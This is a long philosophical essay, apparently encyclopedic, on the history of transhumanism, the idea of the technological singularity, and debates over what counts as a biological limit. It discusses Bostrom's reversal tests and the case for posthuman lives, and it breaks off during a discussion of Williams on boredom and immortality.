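# Transhumanism, biological limits and the singularity

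## What transhumanists value and what the singularity forecasts

Transhumanism is the view that it is desirable to use technology to overcome limits set by human biology, such as ageing, disease and the capacity of the brain. The word also names a loose intellectual movement that took shape in the late 1980s and the 1990s, at first mostly in California and soon in Europe too. The singularity is the prediction that greater-than-human intelligence, or runaway technological change, will transform the world, perhaps abruptly. People often treat the two as one doctrine. Natasha Vita-More, who has been writing transhumanist manifestos since the early 1980s, counts this among the recurrent errors about transhumanism in *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World* (2026).

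### From Huxley to the Declaration

People wanted to overcome their biological limits long before the word "transhumanism" existed. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded one of the movement's main organisations, begins *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) with Gilgamesh, the king of Sumerian legend who searched for immortality, found a herb that would grant it and lost the herb to a snake. At the end of the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet asked whether the time between birth and natural decay need have any limit. In 1923, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that people would use genetics to make themselves taller, healthier and cleverer.

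The best-known early user of the word "transhumanism" was Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, he compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of evolution, without warning and unable to refuse the job. He proposed the word as a name for the belief that the species can transcend itself, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He wanted to achieve this through better education, a kinder social environment, more beautiful towns, slower population growth and techniques of spiritual experience, including mystical ecstasy, which he suggested people could learn as they learn tennis. He did not propose re-engineering the body in the essay.

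Bostrom's history, like many others, dates the word "transhumanism" to that essay. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, uses Huxley's papers to correct this. In February 1951, Huxley sketched what he called a new religion for the future and named it transhumanism. He used the word in public lectures in Washington that April. Others had used it before him, including the French engineer Jean Coutrot in 1937 and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall in 1940.

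The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who taught at New York's New School for Social Research in the 1960s and later renamed himself FM-2030, used "transhuman" as short for "transitional human", meaning someone whose technology, habits and values mark a step towards a posthuman future. His book *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) includes questionnaires for readers to score themselves. The signs of being transhuman included prostheses, plastic surgery, frequent travel, androgyny, lack of religious belief and a dislike of traditional family life. Later transhumanists found this hard to defend. Bostrom remarks that nobody ever explained why having a nose job and flying often should bring a person closer to posthumanity.

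The modern meaning of "transhumanism" dates from 1990, when Max More defined it to cover philosophies of life whose followers want to use science and technology to help intelligent life evolve further and faster, "beyond its currently human form and human limitations". He repeats the definition in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. More, who had moved from Britain to California, had by then co-founded the magazine *Extropy*, and his circle called themselves Extropians. "Extropy" was their metaphor for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. More maintains that he coined "transhumanism" independently and that Huxley never developed the idea into a philosophical position. The first claim is easy to believe, but the second looks too strong given Dunér's work. Huxley treated the word as another name for the "evolutionary humanism" he had spent decades on, and boasted that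 it would in time supersede Marxism and Christian theology.

In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, for transhumanists of all political views; the Extropians had leaned libertarian. That same year, Doug Baily, Anders Sandberg and colleagues set out transhumanists' shared views in *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998). The current version, which dates from 2009, looks forward to overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and humanity's confinement to one planet. Half of its eight articles deal with risk in some way, and one ends by noting that "not all change is progress". The last article favours wide personal choice in matters including life extension, reproduction and memory-enhancing techniques. The history of eugenics lies behind this emphasis on choice. *A History of Transhumanist Thought*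 reports that authorities in the United States forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963. Anyone who has since proposed improving human beings has had to explain how their proposal differs.

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) gives these aims a philosophical basis. Just as chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions or philosophy, Bostrom argues, humans may be unable to understand ways of living, thinking and feeling that are beyond the reach of their present bodies. Some of these might be extremely valuable, and he considers exploring them the core transhumanist value. He sets three conditions: the exploration must not create an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential), technology must advance far enough to make it possible, and ideally everyone, rather than a small elite,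 should have the chance to take part.

Transhumanism grew out of secular humanism, and Bostrom and More both say the two differ in their choice of means. Humanists try to improve people through education and cultural refinement. Transhumanists approve of both but would also apply medicine and technology directly to the organism. By that test, Huxley was still an ordinary humanist in 1957, although he used the new word "transhumanism". The distinction is slightly blurred because More counts psychological methods and the design of organisations as technology. More also claims that human nature is one point on an evolutionary path and that nobody owes it allegiance, which transhumanists accept but humanists need not.

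### Human, transhuman, posthuman

Of these three words only "posthuman" has anything like an exact definition. Bostrom calls a being posthuman if it has at least one posthuman capacity, by which he means a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human being can reach without new technology. Greene (2025), in *Posthuman*, lists the three capacities he has in mind:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
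- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention, and also special faculties such as the appreciation of music, humour or mathematics;
- emotion, where More gives more joy and less anger as examples of what a person might choose.

A being needs only one posthuman capacity to be posthuman in Bostrom's sense, so a woman who stayed vigorous for five hundred years with an ordinary mind would qualify. The definition does not require human ancestry. *What is Transhumanism?*, the movement's own set of questions and answers, which Alexander Chislenko, More, Sandberg and others began in 1998, expressly includes wholly synthetic artificial intelligences. A posthuman world could therefore contain nobody who had ever been human, but Bostrom does not regard that as the ideal. He wants as many existing people as possible to have the opportunity to become posthuman, and he rejects replacing them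 with a new population, however similar or superior.

A transhuman is between a human and a posthuman. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, describes transhumans as beings who already exceed human capacities on the way to the posthuman. *What is Transhumanism?* calls the concept too vague to settle whether people with vaccines and smartphones qualify. A transhumanist is someone who advocates transhumanism, and need not be enhanced.

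"Posthumanism" is also the name of a current in literary and cultural theory, often called critical posthumanism. Its writers question the idea of "the human" as a self-contained rational individual, set apart from animals and machines. They do not seek to upgrade that individual, since they doubt the picture to begin with. A standard work of this kind is N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), whose title puts the change in the past. Bostrom says that Hayles uses a completely different concept, in a footnote preserved in *Por que quiero ser posthumano cuando crezca*, the Spanish version of his essay on wanting to become posthuman. The transhumanist questions and answers more bluntly call it a confusion to suppose that people could become posthuman by thinking of themselves differently; it would take radical changes to brains and bodies, which nobody can make at present. Much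 of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word, and both camps could be right about their own subject.

Bioconservatives oppose using technology to alter human nature. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the most dangerous idea in the world, as More recalls in his Metanexus essay *H+*. Some opponents speak of hubris or of playing God, and many point to Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, in which the state manufactures children in castes and keeps adults docile with a drug. Bostrom answers that the novel's rulers use technology to stunt human capacities and that nobody uses it to increase them. He is right about the plot, but it is less clear that he has answered the worry, which is largely about who would control the technology.

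### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at *x* = 0. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, in a tribute to his colleague John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in any familiar form. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. The conversation must have taken place before 1958, the date More gives for it, because von Neumann died in 1957.

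In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could in turn design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

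In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up Good's idea in a paper on the "technological singularity". He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the term in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil extrapolates from exponential trends in computing. The most familiar is Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles roughly every eighteen months to two years. He is probably the first transhumanist most readers would name, but according to More's essay for Metanexus he resists the label.

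The word "singularity" has meant several things, from a general break in history to a rapid takeoff of self-improving machines, and a claim about one of them may not be evidence for another. They all fit a working definition of a singularity as a predicted transformation of the world by greater-than-human intelligence or runaway technological change.

### Judging and forecasting

A judgement of value is a claim about what would be good, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. "It would be good if people could stay healthy for three hundred years" is a judgement of value. Events cannot prove it wrong, because someone could see ageing abolished and still think it a mistake. Vinge's sentence is a forecast, which one can check by asking whether the means of creating superhuman intelligence existed by 2023, when his thirty years ran out.

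A person can hold transhumanist values without believing the singularity forecast, and vice versa. Someone may want to live much longer but expect biological limits to make every attempt fail, while someone else may expect superintelligent machines within the decade and dread them.

Writers on the subject do not always separate values from forecasts, partly because of how transhumanism is defined. The formal definition that Humanity+ uses affirms both the "possibility and desirability" of fundamentally improving the human condition, which combines a factual claim with a value claim. The *Oxford English Dictionary* entry, as reported by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in *OED adds “transhumanism”* (2008), includes only the factual claim. It defines transhumanism as a belief that the human race *can* evolve beyond its current limitations, so a person who believed this and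 deplored it would count as a transhumanist. The Extropian essay in Telepolis, *From Human to Posthuman*, is more careful and discusses first whether a posthuman condition is possible and then, separately, whether anyone should want it.

Claiming that something is possible is also much weaker than predicting it. Someone can believe that people can overcome ageing without believing that they will, let alone by when. More insists that no specific predictions are essential to transhumanism, though he grants that it depends on very general expectations of continued technological advance. This seems fair, since there is little point in urging people towards something they could never reach.

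Forecasting that people will become posthuman takes more than the claim that it would be valuable. *What is Transhumanism?* calls it almost inevitable that, if civilisation continues to prosper, people will sooner or later have the option of becoming posthuman, and that many will take it unless somebody stops them by force. This forecast assumes that civilisation does continue to prosper, that the technical problems have solutions people can find, and that enough people want the result to pay for it and use it. Only the last assumption has any connection with value, and it requires only that people want posthuman lives, so the forecast would be just as well supported if they were wrong to want them.

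A forecast that a singularity is coming also isn't enough to decide whether to welcome it, hurry it or fight it. That decision requires a view of what the singularity would do to the people who live through it, and of whether their choices can still affect it. In his history of the movement, Bostrom adds the premise that technologies with such extreme effects deserve serious attention even if they are quite unlikely to arrive soon. The premise is reasonable, but opponents of those technologies can use it as well as enthusiasts can.

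The remaining questions are whether the value of overcoming biological limits justifies radical technological change, and whether it gives any support to the forecasts of a singularity.

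## What counts as a biological limit

People use the word "limit" for three things. It can mean an incapacity, something human bodies or brains cannot do. It can mean a shortfall, where a person's body works less well than is normal for the species. Or it can mean an obstacle, a feature of the body that keeps people from something they value. Someone can easily start from an incapacity and end by demanding the removal of an obstacle, without showing that the incapacity keeps people from anything they value.

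Torres (2010), writing as a transhumanist in *What are ‘biological limitations’ anyway?*, points out that nobody, including transhumanists, regards every incapacity as a limitation. A sea squirt can eat its own brain, for example, and a human cannot. Torres concludes that to call a feature a limitation is to judge it undesirable, something people ought to overcome, and that this judgement depends on a system of values. "I am exactly five feet tall" states a fact, and it is a complaint only if the speaker wants something their height prevents, such as a career in basketball. The philosopher Jessica Begon faces the same difficulty in defining disability. Because every human body is incapable of some tasks, she counts as disabilities only the inabilities that restrict opportunities people are entitled to as a matter of justice.

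The idea of a shortfall comes from the philosophy of medicine. In the 1970s Christopher Boorse argued that people are healthy when each part of the body contributes at least as much to survival and reproduction as is typical for their species, age and sex. Norman Daniels later built a theory of fair health care on this definition, arguing that medicine should keep people functioning normally because this protects the range of opportunities open to them. The definition is appealing because biologists could in principle find out who falls short without first agreeing about what makes a life good.

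Height, vaccination, ageing and forgetting show how much the three senses can differ. On the shortfall view, the cause of a person's shortness matters, because shortness from a genetic abnormality is a defect and shortness inherited from short parents is ordinary variation. Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability*, point out that the cause makes no difference to how well the short person's life goes.

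Judging vaccination by the species norm gives an odd result. An unvaccinated body's slow response to a new virus is normal for the species, so by this standard it is not a shortfall, yet nearly everyone who values health wants to improve it. Bostrom accordingly describes vaccination as enhancing the natural immune system. Someone who thinks medicine should only correct shortfalls can answer that a vaccine prevents a future shortfall, the disease itself. This argument would justify vaccination, but also a drug that slowed ageing to prevent heart disease and dementia.

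Ageing cannot be a shortfall on Boorse's account, because he compares people with others of their own age. An eighty-year-old with the lungs of a typical eighty-year-old is healthy by this standard, even if typical eighty-year-olds struggle with stairs. Anyone who calls ageing a limit must therefore mean that people cannot help it or that it is an obstacle. Forgetting is normal too, and whether it is an obstacle depends on what a person forgets, since forgetting to buy milk is a nuisance but forgetting the details of an old humiliation may be welcome.

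The norm also changes over time. Illiteracy was typical of the species until the last century, according to *Defining Disability in an Age of Enhancement*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, but few people would conclude that illiterate peasants were missing nothing. The obstacle sense fits transhumanist arguments much better. It defines a biological limit as a feature of the human organism that prevents something judged worth having or doing. This is a little weaker than Torres's version, since a person can think something worth having and still decide that removing the obstacle would have too many drawbacks.

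### The values behind Bostrom's list

*Transhumanist Values* describes what Bostrom considers the basic human limits. Each limit is an obstacle only if what it prevents is good.

| Limit | Bostrom's examples | Value it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | Seven or eight decades, often too short to finish even one major project | Achievement and the growth of character |
| Intellect | Forgetting the milk; never reaching native fluency in a language learnt as an adult; inability to picture a 200-dimensional sphere | Convenience in the small cases, understanding and truth in the large ones |
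| Body | Vulnerability to disease; no control over metabolic rate; no back-up copy of the mind | Health, safety from death and control over one's own body |
| Senses and special faculties | No sonar or magnetic sense; no perception of infrared or radio signals | Richer and more varied experience |
| Mood, energy and self-control | A largely inherited level of happiness; failed attempts to lose weight or stop smoking | Happiness and the ability to live by one's own ideals |

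Almost everybody wants health and happiness, but a person may not care about hearing radio signals, and Bostrom would have to persuade them that they are missing something. His remark that even tortoises outlive humans doesn't support his case, because it only identifies an incapacity, like the remark about the sea squirt. The gardeners, scholars and city planners who run out of time do give it some support, as does the thought of what Beethoven or Goethe might have become with a few more centuries of vigour. Bostrom admits that they might have become rigid old grumps who talked only about their youth. But he concludes only that people have a reason to find out, and for that he needs only a serious possibility that they would not have.

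One entry includes a limit that no technology could remove. People would like to break any habit easily, but also to form stable habits that are hard to break. Bostrom notes that nobody can have both. The best compromise he suggests is that people could easily shed habits they never chose, and decide more precisely when to acquire a habit and how hard it should be to break. A posthuman would face the same conflict, so human biology does not cause it. Biology only determines where people fall between the two extremes, and technology might move them to a better point. It therefore seems worth asking, before calling any trait a limit, whether its opposite would also be an obstacle.

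### Values borrowed from machines

Torres suspects that transhumanists judge human beings by the standards of technology when they list biological limits. They complain that people think slowly, that the mind stores too little data, and that love and other relationships are unreliable. Speed, storage and reliability are qualities people use to judge machines.

The idea comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their aims to suit the means they have. They grow used to what a tool does well and begin to want that for its own sake, even in parts of life where they would once have thought it out of place. Torres gives the example of wanting love to be more reliable. Someone might want this as a means to happiness, because there would be fewer traumatic break-ups. Someone in the grip of reverse adaptation might instead want reliability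 for its own sake, reasoning that humans are squishy machines, that good machines are reliable, and that humans should therefore be reliable too.

Torres judges a value by whether there are good reasons for holding it and whether it serves human ends, even if it came from technology. This seems right, and it makes the worry less damaging than it first looks. Bostrom's values mostly meet this test. He wants more brainpower because it might help people discover truths, including answers to centuries-old philosophical questions, and people valued truth long before they had computers. The purpose of reading every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall is less clear, unless it is something like understanding, which a person could have while remembering much less.

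A related criticism is that transhumanist values come from the surrounding culture. Levin (2024), in *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical*, argues that the yearning to eliminate ageing reflects attitudes common outside transhumanism: too much reliance on science and technology to solve major problems, thinking in opposites such as young and old, a refusal to accept vulnerability, and growing perfectionism. If she is right, transhumanists are less original than they suppose. But many sound values are also widespread, so Levin still needs to show that these attitudes are mistaken.

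### Therapy, enhancement and well-being

The species norm is also used to separate therapy, which brings people up to normal functioning, from enhancement, which takes them beyond it. According to the medical ethicist Anna Hirsch, writers first tried to define enhancement to set ethical boundaries, often by contrasting it with medical treatment. More recently, some have defined it by its contribution to a person's well-being.

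In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) define an enhancement as something that improves part of an organism beyond its normal healthy state or adds a new capacity. They stress that such an enhancement need not be desirable. A treatment that made people sweat more in the heat would qualify, though most people would have no use for it. The line between medicine and enhancement is also blurred in practice. Bostrom and Sandberg think a vaccine is both preventive medicine and an enhancement, because it protects the patient from disease and leaves the immune system working better than normal.

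Savulescu and Kahane drop the norm. On their "welfarist" account, a disability is any stable physical or psychological property that significantly reduces a person's well-being in given circumstances, not counting harm from social prejudice. By this definition everyone has disabilities. A tendency to allergies is one, and poor impulse control may be a worse one than a missing arm. The same property can also help in one setting and harm in another. Storing spare calories as fat is useful where food is scarce but dangerous where it is plentiful, and deafness would be an advantage amid extremely loud and distracting noise.

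If this is correct, the line between therapy and enhancement loses most of its moral importance. The reason to treat an illness is that it makes life worse, and that reason applies equally to a normal trait that does as much harm. This supports the transhumanist case, but Savulescu and Kahane complicate it by adding that the harm comes from the combination of a person and their circumstances, so changing the circumstances can remove it just as well. The choice between changing the person and changing the circumstances depends on cost, safety, ease and justice. Calling a limit "biological" can hide this choice, because the word suggests that the remedy must be biological too.

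Other philosophers object that the welfarist account makes disability harmful by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* rules out any such definition because the relation between disability and well-being is what is in dispute. Savulescu and Kahane reply that their definition only changes the question to whether a given condition is a disability. Nobody can know whether deafness is a disability in their sense without knowing whether it makes a deaf person's life worse, and for someone in a well-resourced deaf community it might hardly do so. This reply works as long as everyone keeps to the new meaning, but a reader may classify deafness as a disability from habit and then infer from the definition that it must be bad.

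Begon's account would exclude most of Bostrom's list. She denies that lacking an ability is disabling merely because the ability might improve someone's well-being, and it seems unlikely that justice entitles anyone to sonar. Transhumanists can accept this because they only need to claim that unenhanced people could have something better, not that they are disabled.

### Whether to defer to nature's limits

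Some critics consider certain limits good. More (2013) calls this attitude "limitationism" in *Hyperagency as a Core Attraction and Repellant for Transhumanism*. He defines it as the belief that the fundamental limits of human nature, including mortality, are sacrosanct or crucial to dignity, humility or meaning. In an earlier conference abstract, *Hyperagency and Hope*, he attributed it to the political philosopher Michael Sandel, the bioethicist Leon Kass, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and Fukuyama.

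More's main target is Sandel, who objects to "hyperagency", the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to serve human purposes. Sandel wants people to regard their talents as gifts. More argues that a gift requires a giver, so the argument has no force for anyone who does not believe in one. He also complains that Sandel talks mostly about parents designing children, and argues that the objection no longer applies when adults choose for themselves.

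But one of Sandel's arguments doesn't require our talents to have a giver. He argues that people who know their talents are a matter of luck are more willing to share with those who were less lucky. More concedes that this may have some merit, but replies that solidarity born of shared hardship never lasts, and that enhancements would probably become widely available after an initial period. The reply about hardship misses the point, because Sandel is talking about luck, and people can remain aware of their luck in times of plenty.

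Max More dislikes limits that are unchosen and imposed, but he values those people set themselves, as when someone shuts out distractions to concentrate on a single task. This fits habits, since a person may want to be bound by them. But the lack of choice cannot be what makes a limit bad, because nobody chose to be unable to eat their own brain and nobody minds, so he also needs some view of what is worth having.

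Bostrom and Sandberg treat deference to nature as practical advice with "a grain of truth" in it. The human body is a complicated system that nobody fully understands, and interventions in such systems often backfire. They therefore propose asking of any supposed improvement why, if it would be so good, humans have not already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and describe three kinds of satisfactory answer.

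One reason a biological limit may no longer be useful is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. When food was scarce, a bigger or more active brain was hard to feed. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have eased both constraints, so a treatment that moderately increased brain growth before birth might help now, although it would have been harmful on the savannah.

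Another answer is that people want something different from what natural selection favours. Selection favours traits that help to spread genes, so we would not expect humans to have evolved a way to turn off their fertility at will. Many people have good reasons to want one, and contraception provides it.

The remaining answer is that evolution could not make the change, even though it would have helped. The appendix easily becomes infected, which can be fatal without surgery. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so natural selection could not gradually shrink it away without making matters worse at each step, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once. In other cases the materials were never available, as with a titanium skeleton, or there has not been enough time. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, and many people still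 lack it, but lactase pills can help them digest milk.

When none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution. Drugs that keep people awake are one example. Well-fed people have less need of the energy that sleep saves, but sleep also has other functions that researchers do not understand well. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives an example involving memory, in which laboratory mice engineered to remember better also proved more sensitive to pain. Someone offering a memory pill should be able to say what disadvantage it would have had for our ancestors. If they cannot, patients may discover the disadvantage later.

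The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object that the test assumes evolution produces optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the three answers list ways in which it does not. They add that anyone who overrates evolution will raise too many alarms, so a proposal that passes even then deserves more confidence. This answers the objection fairly well. A more serious weakness is that plausible stories about the Pleistocene are easy to invent, and a pass is only as reliable as the story behind it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend the test as a supplement to clinical trials, which is about as far as it can be relied on. The test concerns whether an intervention is likely to work without hidden harm. The person applying it must already have decided whether the result is worth having, most obviously in the case of contraception.

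### The reversal tests

People may also defend existing limits simply because they exist. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer whatever they already have. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had very reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.8 per cent chose the very reliable one.

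Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that status quo bias affects judgements about enhancement. Their main example is a safe and affordable way of raising intelligence, which many people think would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether lowering intelligence would be good. Most will say no. They then need to explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

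The reasoning behind the test treats the goodness of the consequences as a function, *G*(*x*), of average intelligence *x*. If a small increase and a small decrease in *x* would both reduce *G*, the present value of *x* is a local optimum. At most points on a typical graph, a small step in one direction or the other increases *G*, so it would be quite a coincidence if humanity's present average intelligence were a local optimum.

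Sometimes it is no coincidence, and Bostrom and Ord consider four ways of showing this:

- Evolution may have settled on the best value, as it probably has for the ratio of heart size to body size.
- The cost of changing may outweigh the benefit, which could be why the United States has not gone metric.
- The possible losses may be much worse than the possible gains.
- On a person-affecting view, where only benefits and harms to particular people count, there may be no reason to create cleverer people, or to change existing people so much that they become somebody else.

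They argue that none of these succeeds against modest gains in intelligence. But they do not expect the test to favour change in every case. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, so the status quo is better. Sandel's position may also pass the test, since he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

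Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test to answer people who still object to enhancement because of its risks or the burdens of transition. In their scenario, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors can offset it exactly with a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence, and it seems obvious that they should. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than people were before the accident. It would be absurd for the authorities to add more poison to keep intelligence where it is. The outcome in which people are cleverer must therefore be acceptable, and the therapy would have produced the same outcome without the accident. The worries about transition and risk also applied to the second decision, and they did not make adding poison seem reasonable.

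Bostrom and Ord accept that the cases may differ in ways unrelated to consequences, such as the difference between causing an outcome and allowing it. This concession may weaken their argument more than they think. Most people would refuse to poison a reservoir whatever their opinion of average intelligence, so their refusal is poor evidence of that opinion. A fairer version would ask whether they would regret the poison's disappearance. Probably very few would, in which case the argument survives in a less dramatic form.

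The simple test is awkward for some critics when applied to lifespan. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the US President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, worried that much longer lives might be worth less and wondered whether longevity had already increased too much. It then said that it would not wish for shorter lives and that it did not consider the present average ideal either. Bostrom and Ord reasonably complain that the council dropped the question just as it became interesting.

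The test is much less useful for the changes that transhumanists care about most. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Somebody who thinks that neither sixty nor ninety years of health would be better than seventy-five needs to explain why, but somebody who rejects both sixty years and five hundred may simply think that the best figure lies in between, perhaps at a hundred and fifty. One could apply the test again after each small extension, but nobody can tell beforehand how many extensions it would support.

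New capacities raise a different problem for Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. A person with no sonar cannot have less of it, so there is no reverse change to consider, and it need not be a coincidence if zero is the best amount. The philosopher Clarke (2016) also thinks the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believe. He argues that they need to modify it and clarify the burden of proof, and that they overlook one way defenders of the status quo could meet that burden.

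### Circularity

The reversal tests can shift the burden of proof, but transhumanists sometimes seem to hope that the word "limit" will do it for them. The argument would run:

1. Ageing is a biological limit.
2. People ought to overcome biological limits.
3. So people ought to overcome ageing.

One argument for overcoming ageing has two premises: ageing is a biological limit, and people ought to overcome their biological limits. If a limit is an incapacity, the first premise is true, since people cannot stop themselves ageing, but the second is absurd, since it would oblige people to learn to do everything they can't, including eating their own brains. If a limit is a shortfall from the species norm, the first premise is false by Boorse's standard, because ageing is normal. If a limit is something people ought to overcome, the second premise is true by definition, but only people who already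 accept the conclusion will accept the first. If the two premises use different meanings, the conclusion still doesn't follow, but the mistake is harder to see.

The obstacle sense of "limit" avoids the circularity but proves less. In this sense, calling ageing a limit means that it prevents something worth having, which gives people a reason to do something about it. As Savulescu and Kahane say of disability, such a reason is only a starting point. Other considerations may outweigh it, and it may be better to change the surroundings than the body. An advocate of ending ageing therefore has to name the good that ageing prevents, show that people would get it if they stopped ageing, and show that it outweighs the drawbacks. Bostrom's example of a scholar with too many unfinished projects helps with the first task, and would help just as much if Bostrom had never called seventy years a limit.

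## Whether a posthuman life would be better for us

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) is the most thorough attempt to show what people would gain by overcoming their biological limits. Bostrom argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be very good for most people now alive to become posthuman. These claims are separate because a life may be good for whoever has it without being good for a particular person to change into. He expects that some posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are, and allows that a few people might have nothing to gain from becoming posthuman.

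He sorts the possible objections into five levels:

- Level 0: nobody will ever be able to create posthumans.
- Level 1: the attempt would be too risky, difficult or expensive.
- Level 2: posthumans would be bad for society, for instance because of inequality or conflict with humans.
- Level 3: posthuman lives would be worse than human lives.
- Level 4: posthuman lives might be good, but humans could not benefit from becoming posthuman.

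His essay deals only with levels 3 and 4, so even if he is completely right, nobody could conclude from it that a particular treatment is worth its risks or price.

### What people already want

Bostrom does not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People already value long and healthy lives, better understanding and a richer emotional life, and they go to great trouble and expense to get them.
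2. The people best placed to judge, because they already have a lot of these things, generally want still more.
3. It is implausible that further gains would stop being worth having exactly where the present human range ends.
4. So some posthuman lives would probably be very good for the people living them.
5. Most people could acquire posthuman capacities without ceasing to exist and without betraying the commitments that matter most to them.
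6. So becoming posthuman could be very good for most people.

He calls a capacity valuable if it would normally make a person's life go better, as health and money do. There are exceptions, since a robber may murder someone for their money, and a novelist in perfect health may miss the short illness that would have turned a mediocre book into a masterpiece.

The evidence is best for health. In one American poll, 27 per cent of people said they would want to live to 100 or beyond, given what they expected old age to be like. When later asked to imagine that they could reach 100 by dieting carefully, exercising, avoiding stress and giving up smoking and alcohol, 64 per cent said it would be worth it. Bostrom suspects that people answer an idle question with whatever attitude to death their culture approves of, and answer a practical one more honestly. A simpler explanation is that the earlier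 question told people to assume the old age they expected, which many of them probably dreaded, whereas a century of diet and exercise sounds like a century of health. Either way, the 27 per cent figure is poor evidence of how many people would turn down a long life in good health.

He also cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. Researchers asked the patients how much of their remaining time they would give up for excellent health. About 41 per cent would give up none, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. The patients valued their remaining time more than the people who spoke on their behalf had assumed. This is better evidence, since the patients had first-hand knowledge of the life they were judging. But they were judging only a little more of that life, so their answers are much weaker evidence about living for five centuries.

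For intelligence and talent, he relies on the observation that gifted people are at least as eager to improve as everyone else. Musicians may practise for money and applause, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints, and guesses that the most gifted would work at least as hard as the others. If so, improving a talent does not bring diminishing returns the way money does, where another $100 means less to a millionaire than to a pauper. He admits that this is anecdotal, and concedes in a footnote that some people may be gifted because they always cared unusually strongly about their gift. Their eagerness would then reflect an old inclination more than any special knowledge of what the gift is worth. I think this problem deserves more than a footnote, because his second premise depends on gifted people being better judges of a gift's value, not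 just more eager to improve it.

Emotion is the hardest of the three capacities to define. But people try to become calmer, kinder and less afraid, and it makes sense to say their emotional character has improved when they succeed. Bostrom thinks there may also be emotions that no human brain can produce. He compares people today to children who cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love.

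He offers the argument as a reason to believe his theses until somebody finds a mistake in it, not as a proof. People can want what is not worth wanting, and even the best judges now available are neither perfectly rational nor perfectly informed.

### Life without a cut-off age

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, thinks the case for longer life can be much simpler. In *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), he asks whether it would be good to pull an unconscious six-year-old off a railway line or cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating illness, and answers that it obviously would. He then asks about a 95-year-old dying of old age and a 120-year-old who is starting to feel unwell. If life and health are good at six and at 45, he sees no reason for them to become bad later, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to name the age when that happens. On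 his account, transhumanism is ordinary humanism without special cases, and a healthy life of any length is desirable if physics permits it.

Yudkowsky's principle is hard to reject at 95 or 120, but it establishes less than it seems to about very long lives. It implies that every additional healthy century has positive value, so a longer healthy life is always better than a shorter one. It does not follow that a much longer life is much better. If each century were worth half as much as the one before, the total would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, and an endless life would be worth only twice as much as its first century. He objects that an upper bound would be inelegant, but a simple rule, such as "more water is always better", can be wrong.

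The best-known argument that a longer life would eventually lose its value comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. His 1973 essay takes its example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at age 42 for about three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has happened to her, and she is so bored that she no longer wants to live.

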